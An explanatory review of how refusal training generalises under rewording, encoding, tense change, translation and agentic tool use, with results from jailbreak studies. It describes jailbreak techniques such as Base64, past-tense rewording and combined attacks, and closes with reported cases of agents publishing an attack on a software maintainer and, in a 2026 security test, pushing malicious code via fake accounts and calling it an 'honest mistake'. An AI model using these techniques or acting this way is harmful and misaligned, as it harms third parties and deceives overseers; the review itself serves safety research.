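# How far safety fine-tuning generalises beyond its training distribution, and who answers for modified open-weight models

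## What is safety fine-tuning, and what would it mean for it to generalise?

Safety fine-tuning trains a large language model to refuse harmful requests and otherwise behave safely. It follows pretraining, the first stage, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a large body of text, much of it from the internet. A pretrained model can continue almost any text, including one that explains how to commit a crime, because nothing in next-token prediction discourages it. Developers therefore train the model further on examples of how it should answer. Refusal training is the part that uses examples pairing harmful requests with refusals.

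This later training can take far less computing than the pretraining before it. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) report in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that pretraining OpenAI's GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, while the two fine-tuning runs that turned it into the assistant InstructGPT took 4.9 and 60. Safety is also only one of the things developers teach at this stage. The 2.1 million supervised examples for Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, include chat, mathematics and logic puzzles as well as safety. One of the safety sets supplies 10,957 of them, according to the breakdown in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026). Users will send harmful requests unlike any of these examples, and the question of generalisation is whether the model still refuses them.

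### How a model learns to refuse

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the simplest method. Developers collect prompts, write or generate a good answer to each, and adjust the model's weights (the numbers it learned in pretraining) to make each answer more probable given its prompt. For InstructGPT, about 40 contractors helped produce some 13,000 training prompts with answers. Ouyang and colleagues let InstructGPT comply with harmful requests and left refusal for later work. To teach refusal through SFT, developers pair harmful requests with refusals. Meta mixed safety examples with ordinary helpful ones when training its open-weight Llama 3 models, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). It also added "borderline prompts", which look like harmful requests but deserve a proper answer.

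Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts from people's judgements of answers instead of example answers. Ouyang and colleagues asked contractors to rank between four and nine answers to the same prompt. They used the rankings to train a reward model, a second network that reads a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number, higher for answers that people prefer. A reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the language model to maximise this reward minus a penalty for drifting away from the SFT model. The penalty addresses a small generalisation problem within RLHF itself, which is that the reward model is reliable only for answers like those it was trained on.

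Direct preference optimisation (DPO) drops the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that one can rewrite the RLHF objective as a loss on the preference pairs themselves, which training then makes as small as possible:

$$\text{loss}=-\log\sigma\bigl(\beta\,[\,s(y_w)-s(y_l)\,]\bigr),\qquad s(y)=\log\frac{p_\theta(y\mid x)}{p_0(y\mid x)}$$

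Here x is a prompt, y_w the preferred answer and y_l the rejected one. The formula gives the loss for one triple, and training lowers the average loss over D, the set of all triples. p_θ(y | x) is the probability that the model in training, with weights θ, gives answer y to prompt x. p_0 is the same probability for a frozen reference copy, usually the SFT model, so the score s(y) is positive when training has made y more probable. The logistic function σ maps any number to between 0 and 1, log is the natural logarithm, and β sets how strongly the loss ties the model to the reference copy.

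In an invented example, the prompt x asks how to get into a neighbour's locked flat while the neighbour is away. The preferred answer y_w is "I can't help with entering someone else's home. If your neighbour asked you to look in, they or the building manager can give you a key." The rejected answer y_l lists tools and steps. Before training, the model and its reference copy are identical, so both answers score 0 and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. Suppose training makes y_w 20 times as probable as it was and y_l one-twentieth as probable. With β at 0.1, the setting in Kumar, Smith and Yadav's *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), the loss falls to about 0.44.

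Developers often have the model write both answers in the pair. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), a project on safety training in many languages, sampled three answers to each harmful prompt and kept a pair when the model had produced both a natural refusal and an unsafe reply. Ready-made data need more care. Kumar and colleagues had an AI judge check two popular preference sets and found that 82.2% of the "chosen" answers in one of them were unsafe, because "chosen" meant only the safer of the two. DPO on a pair of unsafe answers would teach a model to prefer one harmful answer to another.

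Safety fine-tuning works well on plain requests. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) tested the released stages of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 harmful requests. The pretrained model gave harmful answers to 39.0% of them, and the model after SFT to 3.0%. DPO raised the rate again, and it was 3.9% in the finished model, after a last round of reinforcement learning. The 39.0% probably makes the pretrained model look safer than it is, because off-topic replies also count as safe.

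### Training distribution, shift and generalisation

The training distribution is the range of requests, wordings, languages and settings from which the training examples came. Distribution shift is a difference between that range and the inputs a model receives later. The DPO loss is computed only on requests in D, so training affects the model's responses to other requests only because the same weights handle them all. A model generalises in a weak sense if it refuses new harmful requests from the same range as its examples, and in a stronger sense if it refuses harmful requests under distribution shift. The discussion below concerns the stronger sense.

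Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Reasoning with Guidelines to Elicit and Utilize Knowledge*, borrow an inequality from earlier learning theory to connect the two, and state it informally:

$$\epsilon_{\text{test}}\;\leq\;\epsilon_{\text{train}}+d(p_{\text{train}},p_{\text{test}})+\lambda$$

The error ε is the share of harmful requests that the model answers harmfully. The left side of the inequality contains the error on unfamiliar requests, and the right side contains the error on familiar ones. d is a distance between the two distributions, and λ is a remainder that training cannot remove. The inequality gives only an upper bound, so a large distance makes failure possible but not certain. The distance is measured in the model's internal representation of the requests, where two wordings that a reader finds almost identical may be far apart.

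Researchers can at least detect a shift by comparing the prompts themselves. Kumar and colleagues trained a classifier to tell their training prompts from the prompts in three public safety tests. It scored between 0.964 and 0.998, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. It scored 0.503 when they gave it two random halves of the training data.

Fine-tuning can generalise beyond its examples. More than 96% of the InstructGPT data was in English, yet the model could follow instructions in French and answer questions about code. These are examples of helpfulness generalising, though, rather than safety. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, pointed out that pretraining covers a much wider range of material than safety training, so a model may understand and obey a request in a domain where it was never trained to refuse. They called this mismatched generalisation.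 It is one explanation of jailbreaks, inputs that get a safety-trained model to comply with a request it would normally refuse.

### What can shift

A shift in form keeps the harmful request but expresses it differently, such as in new wording, a cipher or another language. Meta found with Llama 3, for instance, that safety learned in English does not readily transfer to other languages.

When the subject shifts, the model faces a type of harm that its training examples barely cover. Kumar and colleagues sorted their prompts by type of harm and counted a type as rare if it made up less than 5% of the training data. Rare types together made up 14% of training prompts but 39% of test prompts. They started from models whose refusals had already been removed, so any refusals came from the new training. After standard DPO, the models answered harmfully 29.7% of the time on rare types and 16.5%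 on common ones. This suggests that safety training generalises less well to harms it barely covers, though the rare types may also be harder in themselves.

The setting can shift while the request stays the same. Most refusal examples are a single question and answer, but a harmful request may arrive late in a long conversation, inside a document, or in a task where the model can search the web or use other tools. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on the previous generation, recorded more unsafe responses in conversations of several turns than in single exchanges, across the models it compared. The setting also changes when a user turns on a model's "thinking" mode, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. When Latif and colleagues did this with Qwen3, the share of harmful answers on their tests rose from 31.7% to 40.8% in the 1.7-billion-parameter version. In the 8-billion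 version it rose only from 18.3% to 20.0%, which could be chance.

Changes in form, subject and setting affect a model's inputs, whereas further fine-tuning changes the model itself, even if the inputs stay the same. Let h(θ, x) be the chance that a model with weights θ answers the harmful request x harmfully. Testing whether refusal generalises to new inputs means comparing h across familiar and unfamiliar x, with θ fixed. Testing whether it survives modification means comparing h(θ, x) with h(θ′, x) for the same x, where θ′ are the new weights. The inequality above describes a single model, so it doesn't help with the second comparison. Even good results for θ on every existing test would put no limit on h(θ′, x), and ordinary fine-tuning with no bad intent can be enough to weaken refusal. "Persists" would therefore be a better word than "generalises" for refusal that survives modification.

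### Two numbers that need each other

The usual measure of failure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests in a test that the model answers harmfully. Meta calls it a violation rate, and Latif and colleagues call it an unsafe rate. The "attack" may be just the plain request. Three choices about how to measure the rate can change it a great deal.

A jailbreak's measured success rate depends partly on the number of tries. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examined a published comparison in which one jailbreak method scored 89% and another 31%. The first method's score counted a request as broken if any of 392 responses succeeded, while the second had one response per request. A request that succeeds on 1% of tries will succeed at least once in 392 tries about 98% of the time, so the comparison shows little about which method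 is stronger.

The measured rate of harmful responses also depends on the judge, usually another language model that labels each response. If a judge catches a share TPR of the harmful responses and wrongly flags a share FPR of the safe ones, a model with a true rate α will have a measured rate of TPR·α + FPR·(1 − α) on average. Two equally safe models can therefore get different scores if the judge mislabels one model's responses more often. Latif and colleagues scored OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on SORRY-Bench at 3.4% with their own judge and 17.0% with the benchmark's judge, which applies a different rule. With the benchmark's judge, Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, appeared safer than all three commercial models in the comparison.

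The choice of test requests also affects a model's attack success rate. Chouldechova and colleagues found a "harmful" test set that included a question about how to use adult dating apps successfully. There is nothing wrong with answering that question, but doing so raises the model's attack success rate.

Over-refusal is the opposite failure, in which a model refuses a harmless request, often because it resembles a harmful one. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process", which asks how to stop a computer program. Refusal training tends to produce such mistakes. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) argues that this happens because a model learns to react to the innocent features of harmful examples as well as the harmful features.

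A model that refuses every prompt with the same apology has an attack success rate of 0%, which no real model in these studies achieves on SORRY-Bench, but its over-refusal rate is 100%. A model that complies with every prompt has an attack success rate of 100% and an over-refusal rate of 0%. Either rate alone can therefore be perfect in a model that nobody should use. Combining them in one score does not quite solve this. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) uses the F1 score, which balances the share of harmful requests refused against the share of refusals that were deserved. On a test with equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, the model that always apologises would get a respectable 0.67 out of 1 despite being useless.

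The harmless prompts also have to be near the line between harmless and harmful, because a model may answer every request for a recipe and still refuse the question about Python. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) therefore tests matched pairs of harmful and harmless prompts near that line. Reducing one kind of error, answering harmful prompts or refusing harmless ones, often increases the other. When Meta put its separate filter, Llama Guard 3, around the largest Llama 3 model, violations in English fell by 86% and false refusals roughly doubled.

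### Open weights and the people who handle them

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and change. Its training data may still be secret, as *Olmo 3* (2025) observes of the models that much open research builds on, in which case outsiders have to guess what the training distribution was. A company that runs a model on its own servers can add filters and monitor how people use it. Once the weights are public, recipients decide whether to add filters. The only safeguard built into the weights is the model's trained tendency to refuse, and recipients can alter that too.

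The upstream developer is the organisation that trained and released the original model. A modifier changes the weights, by fine-tuning or otherwise, and a redistributor passes original or modified weights on to others. For example, Alibaba is the upstream developer of Qwen2.5-3B. Another team trained that model further for mathematical and other reasoning and released the result as VibeThinker-3B, which makes the team both a modifier and a redistributor. Someone who posts an unchanged copy of either model is only a redistributor.

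The limits of refusal determine what the upstream developer can honestly promise about a model at release, because its tests don't cover every future request or the changes that strangers will make to the weights. A modifier may weaken refusal without noticing, and a redistributor may spread the weakened model under a trusted name. Either could face questions about any resulting harm, under a licence or in court.

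## Does a model still refuse when a harmful request is reworded, encoded or translated?

Much of the research on this question starts from two hypotheses that Wei and colleagues proposed in 2023. One is the mismatched generalisation described above, in which a model can read and obey a kind of input that its refusal training never covered. The other is competing objectives. Developers train a model to predict text, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and some prompts make it hard to do all three. For example, if a user adds harmless-looking rules about how the reply must be worded, a refusal may break those rules, so the model's training to follow instructions works against its training to refuse.

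To test each hypothesis, Wei and colleagues designed attacks based on it and tried them on GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude v1.3 and the older GPT-3.5 Turbo. They used 32 harmful requests based on OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety testing, so the companies had presumably worked hard to block them. They read the responses themselves and labelled each a refusal, an on-topic answer or unclear. The table gives the share of requests that got an on-topic answer.

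| Form of the request | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 3% | 0% |
| With rules that exclude the usual wording of a refusal | 25% | 16% |
| With those rules reversed | 0% | 0% |
| Request and reply both in Base64, a standard encoding of data as text | 34% | 38% |
| Only the request in Base64 | 9% | 0% |
| Several techniques combined | 94% | 81% |
| At least one of 28 attacks | 100% | 100% |

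The reversed rules are a control that makes the prompt just as long and odd. Neither model complied when given them, so the content of the rules must matter, which supports the competing objectives hypothesis. The Base64 results support mismatched generalisation less clearly, because encoding only the request had little effect. Wei and colleagues suggest that the way a reply begins also influences whether the model refuses, and their competing objectives attacks rely on the same effect. The two hypotheses are therefore hard to separate in practice, and the strongest attacks used both mechanisms.

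The combined attack in the table did about as well on 317 further requests that neither model would answer when asked plainly, succeeding on 93% of them with GPT-4 and 87% with Claude. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) builds on this result with the hypothesis that techniques a model resists one at a time can succeed together, because the combination lies further from anything in its safety training.

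In tests reported in 2023, Claude v1.3 refused every harmful request wrapped in role play, probably because Anthropic had trained it against that kind of attack. It also refused a harmless control request in the same wrapping, and it remained vulnerable to other attacks. GPT-3.5 Turbo was safer than GPT-4 against requests encoded in Base64 because it usually couldn't read them, and its responses were unclear 91% of the time. A more capable model can thus have a vulnerability that its predecessor lacked, and Wei and colleagues concluded that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect.

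The evidence for the hypotheses is indirect because OpenAI and Anthropic had not published their safety training data, so outsiders could not check whether encoded requests were missing from it.

### Encoded text and language games

In *Should LLM Safety Be More Than Refusing Harmful Instructions?*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral Large to decode text in nine ciphers and encodings, from Morse code to modern encryption. For each one, they prepared 100 harmful instructions, 100 opening lines of harmful answers and 78 harmless texts. Because the models only had to decode the text, the experiment measured whether harmful content made them hold back, not whether attacks succeeded.

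No model could decode the harder ciphers, and Gemini and Mistral decoded few texts even in the easy ones, so the results are informative only for models that could read the cipher. With the Caesar cipher, which shifts each letter along the alphabet, Claude decoded 99% of harmless texts exactly but only 64% of harmful instructions. A looser score, which credits overlapping words, fell by the same amount, from 1.00 to 0.65. Small decoding mistakes would have lowered the looser score much less, so Claude was probably refusing about a third of the harmful instructions.

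GPT-4o's exact score also fell, from 90% to 76%, but its looser score fell only from 0.98 to 0.95, so the drop in the exact score looks like the result of spelling errors. In Morse code, it decoded 86% of both the harmful instructions and the harmless texts. Claude's refusal therefore carried over to encoded text to some extent, and GPT-4o's hardly at all. However, the harmful and harmless texts came from different sources and may have differed in difficulty.

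It is also debatable whether a model should refuse to decode a harmful instruction. Maskey and colleagues count this as over-refusal, because decoding a question does not answer it. But a developer might reasonably prefer the refusal, at least when the decoded text itself gives dangerous instructions.

The experiment gave some support to the point about equally sophisticated safeguards, because a filter that cannot read a code cannot detect a harmful request until another model has decoded it. When Maskey and colleagues used Llama Guard, a separate filter made by Meta, to check the encoded input, GPT-4o's rate of exactly decoding harmful instructions was 41%, compared with 42% without the filter. When the filter checked GPT-4o's decoded output instead, the rate fell to 5%.

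In *When Safety Alignment Fails to Generalize*, Long, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested how far safety training on encoded requests generalises. They used language games, which, like Pig Latin, change words by a fixed rule and leave them readable to anyone who knows the rule. They invented games whose rules they could vary a little at a time, and tried them on open and closed models. Safety fine-tuning on one form of a game failed to protect a model against even minimal variations of it.

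This is stronger evidence for mismatched generalisation than the Base64 result, because here the experimenters chose the training examples and knew what was missing from them. It also suggests that training on a list of known encodings is a poor approach, since there are endless possible encoding rules and a user can invent a new one in the prompt.

### A change of tense

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, tested a much smaller change than an unusual encoding, which is at least easy to recognise. They had GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrite 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set, as questions about how people had done such things in the past. The questions were still in plain English and on the same harmful subjects. The researchers tried up to 20 rewordings of each request and counted a success if any of them drew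 a harmful answer.

With GPT-4 as the judge, GPT-4o's attack success rate rose from 1% for the plain requests to 88%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rose from 0% to 53%, and Llama 3 8B's from 0% to 27%. A judge based on Llama 3 70B gave lower rates for all three models, including 65% for GPT-4o. A rule-based judge also gave a lower rate than GPT-4 did for GPT-4o (73%), but higher rates for Claude 3.5 Sonnet (61%) and Llama 3 8B (32%).

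The first rewording alone succeeded on 57% of requests with GPT-4o, so allowing 20 attempts raises these figures but does not explain the effect. If every attempt had a 57% chance of success on each request, 20 attempts would succeed on practically all of them, so the 12% on which every attempt failed must have been harder than the rest. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that the rewording worked best on subjects such as hacking and fraud, and less well on harassment, disinformation and sexual content. They suggest that requests on the latter subjects contain more words that signal harm, which would mean that the models relied partly on vocabulary to recognise it.

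Rewording requests in the future tense also worked, though less well than the past tense, succeeding on 61% of requests with GPT-4o and 5% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Training sets may contain more harmful requests about the future, or models may treat questions about history as more innocent. Andriushchenko and Flammarion couldn't tell which because they had no access to the models' training data.

The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 394 past-tense versions of 50 harmful requests, each paired with a refusal, mixed these with ordinary conversations, and tested the model on the other 50 requests. Past-tense attacks succeeded 74% of the time against the original model, which wrongly refused 3% of harmless prompts on similar topics. When refusals made up 2% of the training mix, the attack success rate fell to 24% and over-refusal rose to 6%. At 5%, no attack succeeded, but over-refusal reached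 22%, and at 30% it reached 61%.

The new refusals generalised to 50 requests that were not in the fine-tuning data. The earlier refusals had failed to generalise from one grammatical form to another. Refusal training may therefore generalise quite well to new subjects once a model has seen the form, and a developer who tests only new subjects in the old form would overestimate how reliably the model refuses.

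### Ordinary questions on the same subject

Encoding a request or putting it into the past tense takes deliberate effort. In *Does Safety Training of LLMs Generalize to Semantically Related Natural Prompts?*, Addepalli, Yerram and colleagues (2024) asked whether models also fail on natural questions that nobody has disguised. For each of the 100 JailbreakBench requests, they used language models to write about 1,000 questions related in meaning. They did not ask those models for a jailbreak or adjust questions in response to refusals from the model under test.

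The table shows how often the related questions led to harmful answers. The middle columns give the share of the 100 original requests for which at least 1, 10 or 100 related questions did so.

| Model | Original request succeeded | At least 1 in 1,000 | At least 10 in 1,000 | At least 100 in 1,000 | Average successes per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 89% | 68% | 8% | 36 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0% | 91% | 50% | 2% | 19 |
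| Qwen2.5 72B | 0% | 89% | 68% | 13% | 45 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 29% | 99% | 89% | 53% | 123 |

The first three models refused every original request. Even when Addepalli and colleagues repeated each request 100 times at a setting that makes answers more varied, only 2% or 3% of the requests ever succeeded. They suspect that the newer models had seen these public requests in training. If so, the perfect refusal rate mainly reflects that training.

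GPT-4o's 89% and its average of 36 successes per 1,000 describe the same responses, and they answer different questions. The first matters to someone who is prepared to ask 1,000 questions. The second means that a question picked at random from the set had a 3.6% chance of drawing a harmful answer. For a person who asks ten such questions about one request, the chance of at least one success is no more than

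$$1-(1-0.036)^{10}\approx 0.31$$

on average. The true figure is lower, because the successes were concentrated on some requests while 11% of the requests had none at all.

A failure rate of 3.6% is modest beside the results for tense, but I would not want readers to dismiss it.

Ordinary rewording can get past a model's refusal, so a person who is refused and asks again in different words could do it by accident. With GPT-4o, plain paraphrases of the original requests succeeded 22 times per 1,000 attempts, and at least one paraphrase succeeded for 67% of the requests.

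However, the questions were not a sample of what people really ask. Many contained details from harmful answers that a user new to the subject might never think to include. The judge, GPT-4o mini, also had a harder task than with encoded requests, because some questions on a harmful subject deserve an answer and it is not always obvious when a helpful reply becomes dangerous. The 3.6% is therefore an uncertain estimate of the risk in normal use.

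### From one language to another

Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026), in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, tested whether refusal training in one language makes a model refuse harmful requests in others. They built RefusEU, a set of harmful requests in 12 European languages, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer. They then took public versions of Llama 3.1 whose refusals other people had already removed, and trained them with DPO on different selections of languages. They tested the models on 1,400 new requests per language from the same 14 categories of harm.

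The table shows the attack success rate after each kind of training. Krasnodębska and colleagues class Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian as low-resource, meaning that models are trained on relatively little text in these languages.

| Languages in the DPO training | Training pairs | 8B, all 12 languages | 8B, low-resource | 70B, all 12 languages | 70B, low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
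| None (refusals removed) | 0 | 59.4% | 59.0% | 67.9% | 68.7% |
| English only | 2,889 | 2.5% | 3.3% | 5.1% | 9.1% |
| Six high-resource languages | 17,334 | 3.2% | 3.9% | 2.9% | 5.2% |
| All except English | 31,779 | 2.1% | 2.9% | 2.0% | 2.9% |
| All 12 equally | 34,668 | 3.5% | 6.0% | 0.5% | 0.8% |

Training only in English reduced the 70-billion-parameter model's average failure rate across 12 languages from 67.9% to 5.1%, so much of the effect transferred to the 11 languages absent from the training. The failure rate was still 19.8% in Slovenian and 13.5% in Slovak, compared with 0.05% in English. Training on all 12 languages reduced the Slovenian rate to 1.5% and the Slovak rate to 0.7%.

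Krasnodębska and colleagues' figures show that balanced training gave the 8-billion-parameter model the highest average rate of the four, although their text says it gave the lowest rates for both model sizes. Their conclusion that English alone is not enough therefore rests mainly on the larger model. Balanced training also used 12 times as many examples as English training, so some of the larger model's improvement may come from more data rather than more languages.

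The smaller model may have done well after English training because it reused its English refusals. It often replied in English to requests in other languages, and the share of replies in the right language dropped by nearly 40% for German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian. The larger model nearly always replied in the user's language.

Krasnodębska and colleagues also trained the smaller model on each language separately. After training in Latvian, it still answered 35% of English requests harmfully, but after training in English, it answered only 6.2% of Latvian requests harmfully. Training transferred better between related languages. The rate of harmful answers was 1.9% in Portuguese after training in Spanish, and 3.9% in Polish after training in Czech.

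These experiments may make transfer look easier than it is. Meta had safety-trained the models before anyone removed their refusals, so a little English DPO might have restored refusal behaviour that was still partly there. It could be harder to teach refusal to a model that had never learned it.

All 12 languages are also fairly well represented online compared with many others. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) tested refusal with 572 harmful prompts in each of 14 languages from seven families, using machine translation from English. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026), which covers languages such as Bashkir and Tajik, objects that the 14 languages vary in type but not in how well-resourced they are. It warns that speakers of the least-resourced languages may get systematically weaker protection.

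### Distance from the training examples

If distribution shift causes these failures, models should refuse less reliably as requests move away from the training examples. In the results so far, how different a request looks to a reader does not reliably predict whether a model will refuse it. Changing the tense of requests got past GPT-4o's refusals more often than many encodings got past GPT-4's, and training in English carried over to Portuguese better than training on one language game carried over to a nearly identical one.

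Addepalli and colleagues began to measure distance by scoring how similar each of their questions was to the original request, using a separate model that turns text into a list of numbers. The attack success rate fell as they restricted the test to more similar questions, but with GPT-3.5 Turbo it was still close to 80% at a minimum similarity of 0.7, where 1 is the highest possible score. Part of the fall occurred because they counted an attack as successful if any question about the request worked, and a stricter limit left fewer questions to try.

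In a seminar talk at Sorbonne University, *On distance-dependent jailbreak refusal training*, Wang (2026) presented a more direct design. Wang picked 47 prompts with many close neighbours from WildJailbreak, a collection of more than 80,000 examples. Wang fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B to refuse selected jailbreaks, then tested them on 2,999 other prompts at varying distances from the training examples. The distances were calculated from each model's own internal representation of the prompts, reduced to fewer dimensions.

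This design can show whether refusal improves only near the new examples or at all distances from them, which an average success rate cannot show. If the improvement is only local, developers would need examples of almost every kind of jailbreak. Improvement at all distances would suggest that the model had learned something more general about jailbreaks, but it would also need to be tested on harmless prompts, because a model that refused more of everything would produce the same curve.

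The distances are also measured only from the 47 examples added in the experiment. Wang did not control the three models' earlier training, so a prompt far from those examples may be close to something the developer had already used.

### Whether the answers are any use

Attack success rates do not always take into account whether a harmful answer is correct. Some attacks may degrade a model's answers so much that the instructions in them would not work, and then the rate overstates the danger. Wei and colleagues did not score the quality of answers, though they had the impression that many were informative and accurate.

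Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, found a way to measure the loss without having to judge dangerous instructions. They made models refuse questions with known answers, such as school mathematics, and then used jailbreaks to get the answers anyway. They define the jailbreak tax as the share of the model's accuracy that is lost:

$$\text{tax}=\frac{A_{\text{original}}-A_{\text{jailbroken}}}{A_{\text{original}}}$$

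A_original is the model's accuracy before it learned to refuse the questions, and A_jailbroken is its accuracy on the questions it answered when jailbroken. Llama 3.1 70B originally solved 93.9% of the school problems. An attack in which another model repeatedly rewrote the question had a tax of 91%, which cut its accuracy to about 8%.

Other attacks largely preserved the model's accuracy, including showing it many examples of compliance and fine-tuning it to answer again. Nikolić and colleagues found no clear relation between how often an attack succeeded and how much accuracy the model lost. To test attacks against Claude 3.5 Haiku's own safety training, they rewrote mathematics problems to mention harmful subjects. Some attacks got an answer more than 99% of the time, and the largest loss was 26% of the original accuracy.

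The objection is therefore right about some attacks, and each needs to be measured separately. Ciphers and rare languages probably have a high jailbreak tax. *Jailbreak-Tuning* (2025) found that such attacks produced harmful answers of much lower quality than their refusal rates would suggest. It adds that these attacks may become more dangerous as models get better at those encodings and languages. Nikolić and colleagues found that, for most attacks, the tax was about as high on the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 as on the 8-billion-parameter version. But those models belong to one generation, and most of the attacks compared did not require the model to read a difficult code.

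There is less reason to expect a large loss from a past-tense or ordinary question, because the model has nothing to decode. Nikolić and colleagues did not test either. Past-tense questions had measured success rates of 84% on o1-mini and 78% on o1-preview, two of OpenAI's early reasoning models. Andriushchenko and Flammarion noticed that these models' answers were often vaguer than an attacker would want, so the rates probably overstate the harm.

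Accuracy also matters more for some harms than for others. A wrong step can make weapon instructions useless, but a harassing message can hurt someone without being accurate, and inaccurate advice about drugs may be more dangerous than accurate advice.

### Which failures persist in newer models

The best recent evidence on commercial models concerns encoded text. *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (Rivasseau, 2026) reports that encoding could still get harmful answers from Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3, to a minimal extent from Claude Sonnet 4.5, and from GPT-5.5 only in combination with another known attack. The paper gives demonstrations but no success rates, and the models already have successors. All the demonstrations had reasoning switched off. With reasoning on, the models first worked out the request in plain English, and encoding was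 not enough to overcome their refusals. Older models such as GPT-4 produced only gibberish in the same tests, which fits the 2023 prediction that new abilities would open new gaps.

The evidence on language is more mixed. Krasnodębska and colleagues also tested several released open-weight models. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b (2025) stayed at or below 2% in all 12 European languages, and nearly always refused with the same English sentence. Mistral Nemo (2024) had the highest rates of the models tested. A fairly small model can therefore cover European languages well, but this result doesn't show whether the same is true for Bashkir or Tajik.

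The experiments above on tense and ordinary questions only cover models up to 2024. The past-tense gap may well have closed since then, because a little training data closed it in GPT-3.5 Turbo. Developers also fix published attacks. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that nonsense strings, which another team had optimised to break an older model, worked on 47% of requests with GPT-3.5 Turbo but only 1% with GPT-4o, while the past tense worked on both models.

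This fix is harder to apply to ordinary questions because they have no single form that could be added to the training data. In 2024, GPT-4o refused all the original JailbreakBench requests but still answered some similar ones, so a new model's refusal of the originals would not show that it also refuses similar requests.

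## Does refusal learned in conversation hold when a model acts through tools?

The tests described so far measure how a model responds in text to a harmful request. An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by calling tools, such as a web browser or a command line, reading the results and choosing its next step, sometimes for hours. A harmful plan may not appear in any single message, because each step can look harmless by itself. Much of what the agent reads comes from web pages, files and program output, which look unlike a user's question.

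A model that acts through tools can also cause harm directly. If a chatbot writes a personal attack on someone, a person still has to publish it. Anthropic (2026) describes an agent that itself published an attack on a maintainer of matplotlib, a software library, after he rejected its code. The article was meant to change his mind.

A small chance of harm at each step can add up to a large one over a long task, much as repeated tries raise a jailbreak's success rate. An agent with a 0.5% chance of doing something harmful at each of 200 independent steps has about a 63% chance of doing so at least once. A test of single replies could easily miss a 0.5% chance. Real steps are not independent, and an agent that has begun something harmful may be much more likely to continue.

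### Chatbots and agents in 2024

In *Refusal-Trained LLMs Are Easily Jailbroken as Browser Agents*, Priyanshu Kumar, Elaine Lau and colleagues (2024) tested models on 100 harmful tasks, both as chatbots and as agents controlling a browser. Models that refused a harmful instruction in chat often carried it out in the browser. When people reworded the tasks, the GPT-4o agent attempted 98 of them and the o1-preview agent attempted 63.

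*AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) tested models on 110 malicious tasks in 11 categories, including fraud and harassment, using simulated tools. Without any jailbreak, GPT-4o refused about half of the tasks, Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 85% and Mistral Large 2 about 1%. A simple jailbreak template cut GPT-4o's refusal rate to about 14%. The differences between models suggest that tool use alone does not remove refusal, and that developers had prepared their models for tool use to very different degrees.

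Refusal also often failed in multi-turn conversations without tools. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024), Li, Han and colleagues had people attack defended models over several turns. These attacks succeeded on more than 70% of requests, while automated single-turn attacks had succeeded on less than 10% against the same defences. Because the multi-turn attackers were people rather than programs, the extra turns may explain only part of the difference.

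In all these tests, someone wanted the harmful result. The most informative recent evidence concerns agents that chose harmful ways to carry out their users' permitted requests. Refusal training starts from harmful requests, so it gives a model little direct practice at avoiding harmful methods when the request itself is permitted.

### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tested how well models could attack computer systems. It used a capture-the-flag challenge, in which the model has to retrieve hidden data from a simulated network. AISI ran the challenge 122 times across several models. In 10 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and 2 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Mythos 5 took them in 9 of its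 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

The worst run was an attempted supply-chain attack, which means slipping malicious code into software that others will install. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 first tried permitted methods, which failed. After concluding that the target system got software from GitHub, a site where developers share code, it picked a project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test. It submitted a change containing malicious code and used fake accounts to press for approval. When reviewers objected, it called the problem an "honest mistake", appeared to correct it and tried to add the code again. The maintainer never approved the change, and the run ended only when the model reached its token limit.

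AISI found no real-world harm. But Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026).

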